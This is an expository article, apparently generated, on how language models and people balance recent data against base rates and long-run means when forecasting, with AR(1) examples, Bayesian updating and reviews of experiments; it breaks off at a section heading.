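# How language models weigh recent trends in their context against known fundamentals when forecasting

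## What the right balance between trend and fundamental is

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People now use such models to forecast quantities, such as next year's inflation, and events, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill. The prompt for a forecast usually contains a recent run of data or news and something more stable, which may be a long-run average, a frequency over many earlier cases, or a value that can be calculated from stated facts. A forecaster has to combine the two. Economists have long studied whether people rely too heavily on the recent run, and in the last few years they have begun to study language models in the same way.

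To judge whether a model gives too much weight to the trend or the fundamental, we need to know the right weight. That weight differs from case to case, but for simple processes a short calculation gives it exactly.

### How a language model forecasts from a prompt

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) divides the training of a language model into two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge corpus of raw text. In alignment, developers adjust the weights further so that the model follows instructions, using curated pairs of prompts and answers and human judgements of which answers are better. After that the weights stay fixed, and a user's question changes only the *context*, which is everything the model receives before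 it answers, including instructions, data, news and earlier turns of the conversation.

A language model receives forty past values of a series, a recent news story and a base rate of one in ten all as text, and nothing in the format marks the base rate as more reliable than the story. A statistics program fits an equation to the series and uses it to compute the forecast, whereas a language model generates a continuation that its fixed weights make likely. That continuation may contain a sound estimate, particularly if the model first writes out a calculation or runs code and receives the result as text. It may also repeat a habit from the training data. Gao and colleagues point out that financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums are full of language that projects recent performance forward.

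The *fundamental* is the stable quantity that a forecast should move towards, which may be a long-run mean, a base rate or a computable value. A *base rate* is how often a given kind of event happens in general. The *recent trend* is the latest run of observations or news in the context. How far a forecast should move towards the fundamental depends on the series' *persistence*, written rho, which is the share of a deviation from the mean that should remain, on average, in the next period.

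### A series that returns to its mean

The simplest process in which both trend and fundamental matter is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1). Each new value depends on the one before it:

x(t+1) = m + rho × (x(t) − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run mean and rho lies between 0 and 1. The noise is unpredictable and averages zero, so the forecast with the smallest expected squared error leaves it out and is m + rho × (x(t) − m). This equals rho × x(t) + (1 − rho) × m, a weighted average in which the latest value gets weight rho and the mean gets the rest. For a forecast h periods ahead, the weight on the latest value is rho^h, so the mean gets more weight as h increases.

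Suppose that m is 0, the last value was 50 and the true persistence is 0.4. The best forecast is 0.4 × 50 = 20 for the next period and 0.4 × 20 = 8 for the period after that. A forecaster whose *perceived persistence* (the persistence that their forecasts imply) is 0.7 predicts 35 and then 24.5, which are too high by 15 and 16.5. Economists call this overextrapolation, which means projecting a recent trend further than the process justifies.

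If the true persistence is instead 0.9, the best forecasts are 45 and 40.5, and the same answers of 35 and 24.5 give the mean too much weight. At either end of the range, only one of the two sources of information is useful. When rho is 0, every value is a fresh draw around the mean, so the last value doesn't help predict the next. The best forecast is the last value itself when rho is 1, because the series is then a random walk and has no mean to return to.

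It takes many forecasts to distinguish this kind of mistake from bad luck, because the mistake adds little to the error that noise already causes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, even a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 400. Perceiving 0.7 where the truth is 0.4 raises that by about 43, or roughly 11%.

### The same weighing for events

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) states the usual standard for rational beliefs, which is that new information should change them according to Bayes' law. For an event that either happens or doesn't on each occasion, Bayes' law reduces to counting, provided the forecaster can say how many observations the base rate should count as.

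If a base rate of 10% is given the weight of 20 observations, it counts as 2 occurrences in 20 imaginary trials. If the event then occurs in 4 of 5 real trials, the combined record is 6 occurrences in 25 trials, and the forecast should be 24%. This is far below the recent frequency of 80% because only 5 of the 25 trials are recent. It is also more than double the base rate, and a forecaster who stayed at 10% would be ignoring evidence.

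The result depends heavily on the number 20. In the standard model behind this calculation (a Beta distribution for the unknown rate), that number reflects how much the true rates of comparable cases differ from one another. The more alike the cases are, the more observations their average counts for.

| Observations the 10% base rate is worth | Typical spread of true rates around 10% (standard deviation) | Forecast after 4 occurrences in 5 trials |
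|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 percentage points | 60% |
| 5 | 12 percentage points | 45% |
| 20 | 7 percentage points | 24% |
| 200 | 2 percentage points | 12% |

Machines with the same make and service schedule break down at similar rates, so a bad week for one machine should change its forecast only a little. Countries differ much more in how often their governments fall, so a run of recent crises should get a good deal of weight. Recent data should also get more weight when there is more of it. If the 10% base rate still counts as 20 observations, 40 occurrences in 50 trials would give a forecast of (2 + 40)/(20 + 50), or 60%.

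The calculation assumes that the five trials are independent. Five news stories about one incident are closer to one trial than to five, and a forecaster who counts them separately will adjust the forecast too far even if the base rate and arithmetic are correct.

Forecasts of a quantity from a noisy signal follow the same pattern. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) write the rational update as the old forecast plus a fraction of the gap between the signal and the old forecast. In their experiment the fraction is d/(1 + d), where d is the variance of the shocks to the quantity divided by the variance of the errors in the signal. They set the two variances equal, so the correct fraction is one half, and a participant who expected 10 and received a signal of 16 should have revised the forecast to 13. In the example with the 10% base rate,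 the fraction is 5/25, or one fifth, and 10% plus one fifth of the 70-point gap is again 24%.

### Overreaction, underreaction and scoring

*Overreaction* means moving a forecast further than new evidence warrants, and *underreaction* means moving it less far. Both terms compare a forecast with a benchmark, so the size of a move alone can't show which has occurred. Going from 10% to 60% after four occurrences in five trials is overreaction if the base rate deserves as much weight as 20 observations, but exactly right if it deserves the weight of 2. In an AR(1) series, perceived persistence above the true value indicates overreaction to the latest observation, and perceived persistence below it indicates underreaction. When the process is unknown, as it is for most real data, researchers often test whether forecast revisions predict forecast errors, though this method has its own flaws.

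The same people can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 participants a question with two equally likely answers, then a signal that was correct with a known probability p. A Bayesian would move from 50% to p. Participants moved too far when p was below 0.6 and not far enough when it was two thirds or more, switching at about 0.64. They treated very weak signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. The paper reports a similar pattern in the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Months before an option expired, when a day's news holds little information about the final value, the beliefs implied by prices moved too much. In the last two weeks they moved by the right amount or too little. A forecaster's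 measured tendency to overreact to weak evidence is therefore a poor guide to how the same forecaster will respond to strong evidence.

Outside the laboratory nobody can compute the ideal 24%, so researchers have to judge probabilities against what happens. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 24% chance, about 24% of them happen, and about 90% of outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 90% intervals. The *Brier score* for yes-or-no questions is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

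If the true probability of an event is 24%, a forecast of 24% has an expected Brier score of 0.182. Forecasting the base rate of 10% is only slightly worse, at 0.202. Forecasting the recent frequency of 80% gives 0.496, nearly twice the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The penalty grows with the square of the forecast's distance from the true probability, so it is large for forecasters who simply adopt the frequency in a short run of events.

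Calibration alone is a weak test of how well a forecaster weighs evidence. Suppose half of a set of events have a true probability of 2% and the other half 18%. A forecaster who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.090 (lower is better). One who tells the two halves apart is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.084. Using case-specific evidence therefore improves the Brier score, but the gain can be so small that it takes many questions to detect.

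### How people forecast an autoregressive series

*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how people weigh a recent value against a mean. Participants forecast computer-generated AR(1) series, so the researchers knew the right answer in every round. The design is simple enough that Gao and colleagues and Bini and colleagues later used it to test language models.

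A 2021 draft with the same title, *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues), gives the details. The baseline experiment recruited 207 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each to one of six persistence levels (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1). The series had a mean of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 20. Participants were told only that it was a "stable random process". They saw 40 past values and then played 40 rounds, in each forecasting the next two values before seeing the first of them. Payment rose with accuracy. A rational forecaster could expect about 2,800 points in total, and participants averaged about 2,000.

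The authors estimated perceived persistence by regressing next-period forecasts on the latest value. The table compares their estimates with the true values and applies both to a last value of 50, as in the worked example above.

| True persistence | Perceived persistence | Best forecast after a value of 50 | Forecast at the perceived persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 10 | 31 |
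| 0.4 | 0.77 | 20 | 38.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 40 | 45.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |

People adjusted to the series they saw, since perceived persistence rises down the whole column, but they adjusted too little. The gap between perceived and actual persistence is widest where the latest value is least informative. When that value carried no information, people still moved their forecasts almost half of the way towards it. The bias vanished for the random walk, where following the last value is correct. Overreaction was also stronger in forecasts further ahead.

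Afrouzi and colleagues showed that an ordinary least-squares regression on the past values participants saw recovers roughly the true persistence, so participants had enough information to estimate it. They knew neither the mean nor the persistence at the start, and leaning towards high persistence was reasonable if most series that people meet in life are persistent. But that starting assumption should have faded as more values came in, and the distance between people's forecasts and the regression's changed little over the 40 rounds. Statistical training did not help much either. Among 204 MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, those who learned that the series was an AR(1) process overreacted about as much as those who did not.

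The experiment by Duffy and colleagues undermines most of the remaining defence, because participants overreacted even when told the formula and its parameter values. In the version without noisy private signals, they overreacted more at a persistence of 0 than at 0.6. Linta (2026), in *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback*, also found more overreaction at a persistence of 0 than at 0.9, in a laboratory experiment with 143 participants in Toulouse.

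Telling people the fundamental has a modest effect on their forecasts. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues report a further test in their *Internet Appendix*, in which they told some participants that the long-run mean was zero. This cut the bias by about a third on the most favourable estimate, which was only weakly significant. With an adjustment for differences in participants' general optimism, the reduction was about a fifth and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raising the pay for accuracy made no measurable difference. Changing the screen worked better. The bias shrank when the researchers drew a red line at zero, and also when they made participants click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast.

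That result fits the explanation Afrouzi and colleagues favour. In their model, people easily recall the most recent value, but using older data takes effort. They start with the most recent value as their guess at the long-run mean and only partly correct it. The numbers in the table are roughly what we would expect if participants knew the persistence but placed the mean about halfway between its true value and the latest observation.

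Misjudging the mean and misjudging the persistence can produce the same forecast one period ahead. Suppose the true mean is 0, the true persistence is 0.4 and the last value is 50. A forecaster who wrongly puts the mean at 25 predicts 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35, and one who wrongly puts the persistence at 0.7 predicts 0.7 × 50 = 35. Ten periods ahead, the first predicts about 25 and the second about 1.4. Afrouzi and colleagues still found overreaction at ten periods, which is evidence against mistaken persistence as the only cause. Duffy and colleagues instead estimated that most of their participants had the long-run mean about right and overstated the persistence, but they asked only for forecasts of the current and next period, where the two explanations are harder to tell apart.

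Human forecasters do not always overreact. Afrouzi and colleagues found signs of underreaction for most firms in stock analysts' forecasts of company sales. The link with persistence held there too, as forecasts leaned more towards overreaction for firms with less persistent sales growth.

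## Forecasts of simulated series with a known rule

Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment on people needs few changes to work on a language model. The researcher still knows the best forecast in every round, and the model can't recall the answer because a newly generated series can't be in its training data.

Two studies report versions of this experiment in detail, and their results seem to conflict. Bini and colleagues found that the larger models of 2023 and 2024 forecast the next value almost rationally, while Gao and colleagues found that a 2025 model overreacted at every level of persistence.

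### Forecasts from a chart

Bini and colleagues kept the mean, noise and six persistence levels of the human experiment, and generated 100 series for each level. They tested the six models that could accept images: GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google.

In the first round, the model received a chart of 40 values, was told they came from a "stable random process", and forecast values 41 and 42. The researchers then sent a new chart that included the true value 41, along with the conversation so far, and asked for values 42 and 43. Each series ran for five rounds. Models sometimes did not give a specific number, so the researchers instructed them in the prompt to always give one. To estimate perceived persistence, the researchers regressed the forecasts on the latest value, as Afrouzi and colleagues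 had done.

In forecasts one period ahead, the perceived persistence of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the true value at all six levels. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overstated persistence, and did so by more when true persistence was lower, as people do. The larger models' accuracy is unlikely to come from failing to read the chart. A model that couldn't read it would make forecasts unrelated to the latest value, so its perceived persistence would be near 0 throughout, which is correct at only one of the six levels.

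Bini and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. On ten separate psychology questions about beliefs, they also found that larger models were 24 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than smaller models of the same generation. But the comparison on simulated series uses only three pairs of models. The companies have not published the models' sizes, so the parameter counts are unofficial estimates, and there is no estimate for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's worse forecasts also can't come from a general lack of ability, because it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (88.7 against 86.5).

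### Longer horizons and a fuller description

In a second experiment, the models forecast the next value and the value five periods ahead. In the five-period forecasts, even the larger models overstated persistence, again most strongly when true persistence was low. People's forecasts also get worse the further ahead they predict.

Perceived persistence can make this bias look larger than its effect on the forecasts. When forecasting five periods ahead, the correct weight on the latest value is rho^5, so the researchers recover perceived persistence by taking the fifth root of the model's weight, which turns small weights into much larger numbers. Suppose that true persistence is 0.4 and the latest value is 50. The correct weight is about 0.01, so the best forecast is 0.5. A model that gives the latest value a weight of 0.1 forecasts 5, and its perceived persistence is 0.63, the fifth root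 of 0.1. That overestimate would produce an error of 11.5 points one period ahead, but five periods ahead the error is 4.5 points, in a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 20.

Researchers' explanations for the human bias are also hard to apply to this one. A forecaster who overstates the persistence, or who places the mean too close to the latest value, should also go wrong one period ahead, and these models did not. They may have reduced their forecasts too little as the horizon grew. If the true persistence were 0.4 and a model gave the correct one-period forecast, then repeated it as its five-period forecast, its perceived persistence would be 0.4 at one period and 0.83 at five. Bini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

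In the third experiment, the prompt described the series as "a fixed and stationary AR(1) process" and gave the formula, with a persistence somewhere between 0 and 1. With this information, the larger models overstated persistence in their one-period forecasts, which had been close to rational under the earlier, vaguer description. The MIT students in the human experiment had overreacted about as much with this information as without it.

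Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information, even when useful, can overload a model. The technical name may instead have influenced the model. Textbook and economic examples of AR(1) processes tend to be quite persistent, and a model might use a typical value from them instead of estimating the persistence from the chart. The prompt gave the form of the rule but not its numbers, so the model still had to estimate the mean and persistence from a picture. The result therefore does not show how a model behaves when it is given the fundamental itself.

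### Forecasts from a list of numbers

Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They used the same mean, noise and persistence levels but gave the past values as text. They asked the model to forecast how far each of the next two values would differ from the present one, rather than the values themselves. They chose this wording because people who look at a graph seem to start from the last point and judge where the line will move from there.

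They measured overreaction with the *error-revision coefficient*, b. The model forecasts each value in the series twice, first two periods ahead and then one period ahead. The revision is the second forecast minus the first, and the error is the outcome minus the second forecast. Suppose a model first forecasts 10, raises this to 30 after a high observation, and the outcome is 20. The revision is +20 and the error is −10. If errors followed revisions in this proportion on average, b would be −0.5. A rational forecaster's errors can't be predicted from anything known when the forecast was made, so b would be 0.

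The table gives the coefficients for three prompts, each estimated from 1,248 forecasts per persistence level. For comparison, the last column gives b for a forecaster who always repeats the latest value. For an AR(1) series, this b is −(1 − rho)/2.

| True persistence | Baseline prompt | "Rational investor" prompt | Warning against extrapolation | Always repeating the latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
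| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | 0 |

All of the model's coefficients are statistically significant at the 1% level. With the baseline prompt, the model overreacted most when persistence was low, as people do. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) also reports stronger extrapolation for less persistent simulated series.

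At low persistence, b is a poor measure of how large the overreaction is. When persistence is 0, b is −0.5 both for a forecaster who copies the latest value and for one who moves just 1% of the way towards it at both horizons. The spread of the forecasts is more informative. At a persistence of 0 the best forecast is always 0, but Qwen3-32B's one-period forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series (20). At 0.4 the standard deviation was 21.3, compared with about 8.7 for the best forecasts. We would expect this if the model mostly took the latest value and added a small change.

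Copying the latest value can't be the whole explanation, because from a persistence of 0.2 upwards the model's b is more negative than copying would produce. The clearest case is the random walk in the bottom row, where the latest value is the best forecast but b was still −0.26. A model would get about this figure if it expected every rise or fall to be followed by another 45% as large, which is overextrapolation in the ordinary sense. It would get the same figure if its forecasts were centred on the latest value but varied erratically around it, with a standard deviation of about 15. Gao and colleagues had the model pick the most likely token at each step, which removes nearly all randomness from the output, but a model run this way can still make erratic errors from one series to the next.

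### Telling the model to be rational

For the second column of coefficients, Gao and colleagues added the sentence "You are a sophisticated rational investor" to the start of the same prompt, which made almost no difference. For the next column, they instead added a paragraph that defined extrapolation bias, mentioned base rates and possible reversion, and told the model to avoid the bias.

The warning reduced b by 4% at a persistence of 0, 22% at 0.4 and 51% at 0.8, so the reduction was smallest where overreaction hurt forecasts most. This pattern is strange if the warning made the model weigh the evidence better, since the latest value deserves no weight at a persistence of 0 and a good deal at 0.8. A general warning contains no information about the particular series, so a model would still have to estimate the persistence from the 40 numbers to follow it well.

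Bini and colleagues tried a similar role instruction on their psychology questions, not on the series. They told 12 models to answer as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. On the ten questions about beliefs, the share of rational answers rose by 3.3 percentage points, which was significant only at the 10% level, and the share of human-like wrong answers hardly changed. An instruction to answer as an ordinary retail investor had no detectable effect on these questions.

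On three questions about risky choices, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the role instruction, but this did not improve the answers. When they instead added a summary of well-known human biases and told the models to avoid them, the share of rational answers fell by 29 percentage points. These questions were about preferences, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting. Together with the third chart experiment, though, they are a reason not to assume that a more informative prompt will produce a more rational answer.

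### Why the two studies differ

Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Bini and colleagues cite unofficial estimates that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro each have about a trillion parameters, while Claude 3 Haiku has 20 billion and Gemini 1.5 Flash has 30 billion. Qwen3-32B is close in size to Haiku and Flash, and all three overreacted.

The wording of the question is another likely cause. Suppose a series has a mean of 0 and a persistence of 0, and its latest value is 50. The correct answer is 0 if the question asks for the next value and −50 if it asks for the change. A model that tends to give small numbers would look perfectly rational on the first question, because the fundamental is also 0. On the second, the same small answer would imply a next value near 50, which would look like the greatest possible overreaction. Gao and colleagues wanted to imitate the way people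 anchor on the last point, and in doing so they may have created some of the anchoring they measured.

Showing the series as a chart rather than a list of numbers could also affect the forecasts. A chart shows the whole series, so a reader can see that it keeps crossing the same level. In a list, the latest value comes last, and the model has to infer the mean from 40 figures. Afrouzi and colleagues found that a line drawn at zero reduced the bias in people, so a visible mean plausibly helps. It clearly doesn't remove the bias, since GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overstated persistence when given charts.

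The choice of measure may also matter. Perceived persistence is an average relationship between forecasts and the latest value, so erratic errors cancel out of it, but they do not cancel out of b. At a persistence of 0, a model whose forecasts scattered slightly around the correct answer of 0 would have a perceived persistence of 0 and a b of about −0.5. GPT-4 might therefore have shown a negative b in the charts experiment, even though its perceived persistence was right.

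The forecast horizon alone can't explain why b was not 0 for Qwen3-32B, even though Gao and colleagues used two-period forecasts to calculate revisions and Bini and colleagues found more bias at longer horizons. If the one-period forecasts were the best possible, their errors would be pure noise and b would be 0, however bad the two-period forecasts were. Qwen3-32B must therefore have made systematic errors one period ahead.

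Bini and colleagues compared larger and smaller models on the same charts, and short and long horizons on the same models. But neither study tested the same model with both charts and lists of numbers, or on forecasts of both levels and changes. Researchers could settle much of the question fairly easily by giving Qwen3-32B the same numbers, asking for levels, and estimating its perceived persistence.

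### Newer models with code

These models are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, the other five in the charts experiment from 2024, and Qwen3-32B from 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the autoregressive experiments on models released in 2026, or on any model with a tool for running code.

Code ought to make this task easy. A regression on 40 values estimates the persistence with a standard error of at most about 0.16 and a slight downward bias, so a model that ran one and used the result would not overstate persistence on average. *TimeThink* (2026) gives some idea of when such tools help. With a Python interpreter and the raw values of each series, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older relative of Qwen3-32B, scored 83.7 on the simplest questions about synthetic series, which short programs could answer exactly, but only 25.8 on a set of real-world questions. The questions were about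 the content of a series, however, and did not require forecasts.

The closest thing to a test of current models is a study of simulated stock returns, *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026). It tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra at their developers' high reasoning settings, along with Qwen3-32B. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could plan its own analysis, run Python and look at the results before answering. Each received 700 months of returns and eight other series that might predict them. It then had to build a model that would beat the historical mean over the following 360 months, or conclude that no model would.

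In 110 of the 350 samples, none of the eight series predicted returns, which varied randomly around a constant, so a forecaster could do no better than estimate the mean. Opus nevertheless concluded that it could beat that estimate in 34% of these samples, Sol in 16%, Terra in 44% and Qwen3-32B in 35%. A standard regression test, adjusted for the number of predictors tried, found a false signal in 8%.

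This mistake differs from following the latest value, because the agents had hundreds of observations and gave up the fundamental for a pattern that had arisen by chance. The task also encouraged them to find something and set no standard of evidence. Liu therefore repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the three commercial agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for everything they had tried. The table compares runs with and without this sentence. The columns on real signals cover 80 samples in which one series explained 1% of the variance of returns.

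| | False signals, no rule | False signals, 5% rule | Real signals found, no rule | Real signals found, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The one-sentence rule nearly eliminated false signals, but Sol and Terra then missed most of the real ones. A regression test strict enough to allow only 1% false signals would still find about 25% of the real signals, so these two agents became more cautious than the rule required. They went from giving weak evidence too much weight to giving it too little. Opus found 45% of the real signals, compared with about 39% for a regression test with a similar rate of false signals.

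A sentence about earlier research also had a large effect. In a separate set of 160 samples, Sol claimed to beat the mean in 19% of cases when told that such forecasting was very unlikely to work, and in 59% when told that prior research indicated a real signal. The rates were 32% and 61% for Opus, and 34% and 87% for Terra. Some change is reasonable, because prior evidence should count for a lot when the data are weak. The sentences contained no numbers, so it is impossible to calculate how much change would have been correct.

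The agents were also too confident in the models they built. When Opus claimed that its model would beat the historical mean, it gave an average probability of 59%, but the model did so 41% of the time. The gap was larger for Terra (66% against 35%) and largest for Qwen3-32B (54% against 8%). Gao and colleagues had found overreaction in Qwen3-32B, and it still forecast poorly with access to Python. When the real signal was strongest, using Qwen3-32B's model whenever the agent claimed it would beat the mean, and the mean otherwise, would have produced a squared error almost 6% higher than always using the mean. The same policy with the commercial agents would have reduced the error by 0.16% to 0.17%, compared with 0.23% for the regression test.

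### Forecasts of simulated worlds

An AR(1) series with a persistence below 1 tends to return to its mean, so a model that stays close to recent values will appear to overreact. Simulations in which quantities grow over time can separate staying close to recent values from a tendency to project trends. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used three such simulations: the city-building game Micropolis, the civilisation strategy game FreeCiv and the disease model Starsim. They paused each simulated world, wrote a report on its current state and history, and asked 24 language models what would happen next. They then replayed the world from the same point, usually 1,000 times with different random numbers, to find the true distribution of outcomes. They set the models to their lowest level of reasoning where they could.

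In FreeCiv most quantities grew strongly after the pause, and the models' forecasts were too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 55.8% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical US measles cases, where 82.3% of outcomes were above the predicted 75th percentile at 20 weeks.

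This result fits a tendency to stay too close to the latest value, and is the opposite of what we would expect from models that project trends too far. Staying too close to the latest value makes forecasts too extreme when a series returns to its mean and too low when it grows. The spread of Qwen3-32B's forecasts in the autoregressive experiment also fit this tendency. The link between the two results is tentative because the models and tasks differ. A low 75th percentile can also come from a range that is too narrow around a correct central forecast.

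Lee and colleagues compared the models with a simple rule that takes the present value and adds the average change over the same period in other simulated worlds. No model beat this rule in FreeCiv, where its error score was 0.070 and the best model's was 0.402. Eleven of the 24 models beat it in Micropolis, and 19 did in Starsim. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the rule uses data from other worlds that the models never saw. Starsim allows a fairer one, because the report given to the models included the parameters of the disease, so they could have computed the fundamental themselves. A forecast made by putting the reported figures into the standard epidemic equations beat 17 of the 24 models.

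The FreeCiv experiment also tested how models respond to new evidence. After the models made a first forecast, the researchers revealed one true fact about the future of the game and asked the same question again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they adjusted by the wrong amount, so their forecasts were no more accurate on average than before. These errors varied between groups of questions, and the models showed no general tendency to overreact or underreact.

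## Tests that state the base rate or other fundamentals in the prompt

In the autoregressive experiments, a model had to estimate the mean and the persistence from the data, so a bad forecast could come from a bad estimate. Stating the fundamental in the prompt removes that source of error. Bini and colleagues found that naming the type of process made the larger models' forecasts worse, but their description did not include the numbers. Other researchers have given models both the observations and a number, such as a coin's bias or the prior probability of an urn.

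The results depend heavily on the model. Small models that answer immediately use a stated number poorly. Recent models that reason first can combine it exactly with the evidence, at least when the prompt also specifies how informative the evidence is.

### A stated bias and a run of coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Some prompts began with a statement that the speaker's coins land on heads a certain percentage of the time, and ended partway through a sentence reporting a flip, just before the result.

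A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the researchers could get a forecast without asking for a number. They took the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to sum to 1. If a model gives "heads" 0.30 and "tails" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, its implied probability of heads is 75%. They averaged the results over 50 wordings.

When the prompt didn't state the coin's bias, every model favoured heads. Stating a bias hardly affected the models that had only been pretrained, which generally gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the stated value. The instruction-tuned versions did better, especially when the stated bias was 0% or 100%, but they still leaned towards heads. Within the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

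Other prompts conveyed the bias through a list of past flips. Three flips brought the models' probabilities much closer to the true bias, and longer lists brought them closer still, though some error remained after 100 flips.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that evidence in the context outweighs an explicit statement of the coin's bias. They base this mainly on a comparison of separate experiments, one that stated the bias and one that showed flips. Some Pythia runs seem to have included both, but in those runs the flips agreed with the stated bias. The results therefore do not show how far ten contrary flips would move a model away from a stated 20%. A model that has only been pretrained also has not been trained to follow instructions, so the fact that it neglects the statement is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond.

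### How much a stated rate should count

A percentage alone doesn't determine the right forecast, because it doesn't indicate how much new evidence should change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) sets out what a Bayesian should do under several readings. If the prompt tells the model to assume a bias of 20%, the correct forecast stays at 20% regardless of the flips. If the prompt gives the record of earlier flips behind the figure, a Bayesian counts them together with the new ones, like the imaginary trials in the earlier calculation for a base rate of 10%.

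A claim from a fallible source works differently. Suppose the source is right with probability r and otherwise tells us nothing about the coin. After k heads in m flips, the probability that the source was right about a stated rate s is

r × L / (r × L + (1 − r) × A)

Here L is s^k × (1 − s)^(m − k), the likelihood of the flips if the stated rate is true. A is their average likelihood over all possible biases, which equals k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!.

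With a stated rate of 20%, a source that is right 90% of the time, and 7 heads in 10 flips, L is about 0.0000066 and A is about 0.00076. The probability that the source was right falls from 90% to 7%. A forecaster who ignored the stated rate and started by treating every bias as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one head and one tail to the count, would forecast (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. The correct forecast is 7% of the way from 67% to the stated 20%, which gives 63%. The table compares this reading with three others.

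| Heads in 10 flips | Told to assume 20% | 20% counts as 20 earlier flips | Source of the 20% is right 9 times in 10 | Statement ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% | 28% | 50% |
| 7 | 20% | 37% | 63% | 67% |

When the flips fit the stated rate, all the readings that use that rate lead to the same forecast. With five heads, the two Bayesian compromises still give similar forecasts. With seven, the forecaster who doubts the source gives the stated rate almost no weight, and a forecast of 63% may be correct even though it looks like neglect of the base rate. To test whether a model underweights a base rate, researchers should therefore state how many cases the rate is based on or tell the model to take it as given.

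### Old flips and new ones

Gupta and colleagues also measured how quickly the models forget. They generated sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 75% for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. A Bayesian who believes that the bias never changes counts all flips equally, and this rule fitted the models' probabilities poorly. The fit improved when the researchers multiplied the accumulated counts of heads and tails by a factor γ (gamma) before adding each new flip. With γ below 1, old flips fade, and in the long run the forecast contains only 1/(1 − γ) flips' worth of evidence. For the three models with both versions in their results, the figures are:

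| Model | γ after pretraining only | Flips' worth of evidence | γ after instruction training | Flips' worth of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues write that instruction training generally makes models discount old flips faster, but the instruction-tuned Mistral model discounts them more slowly than its base model. They also call the discount slight, which is hard to reconcile with a γ of 0.47, where the latest flip alone gets 53% of the weight. For a fair coin, forecasts made with that γ would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, compared with 5 for a plain average of 100 flips.

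Some forgetting made sense in this experiment because the bias did change. But if the same rule applies to a starting belief, that belief fades just as fast. After ten new flips, a starting belief worth 20 flips would count for 5.6 flips at a γ of 0.88 and about a hundredth of a flip at 0.47. Under this formula, a short recent run could erase a base rate stated in words, but no one has established that models treat stated base rates this way.

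### Urns, cards and the strength of a signal

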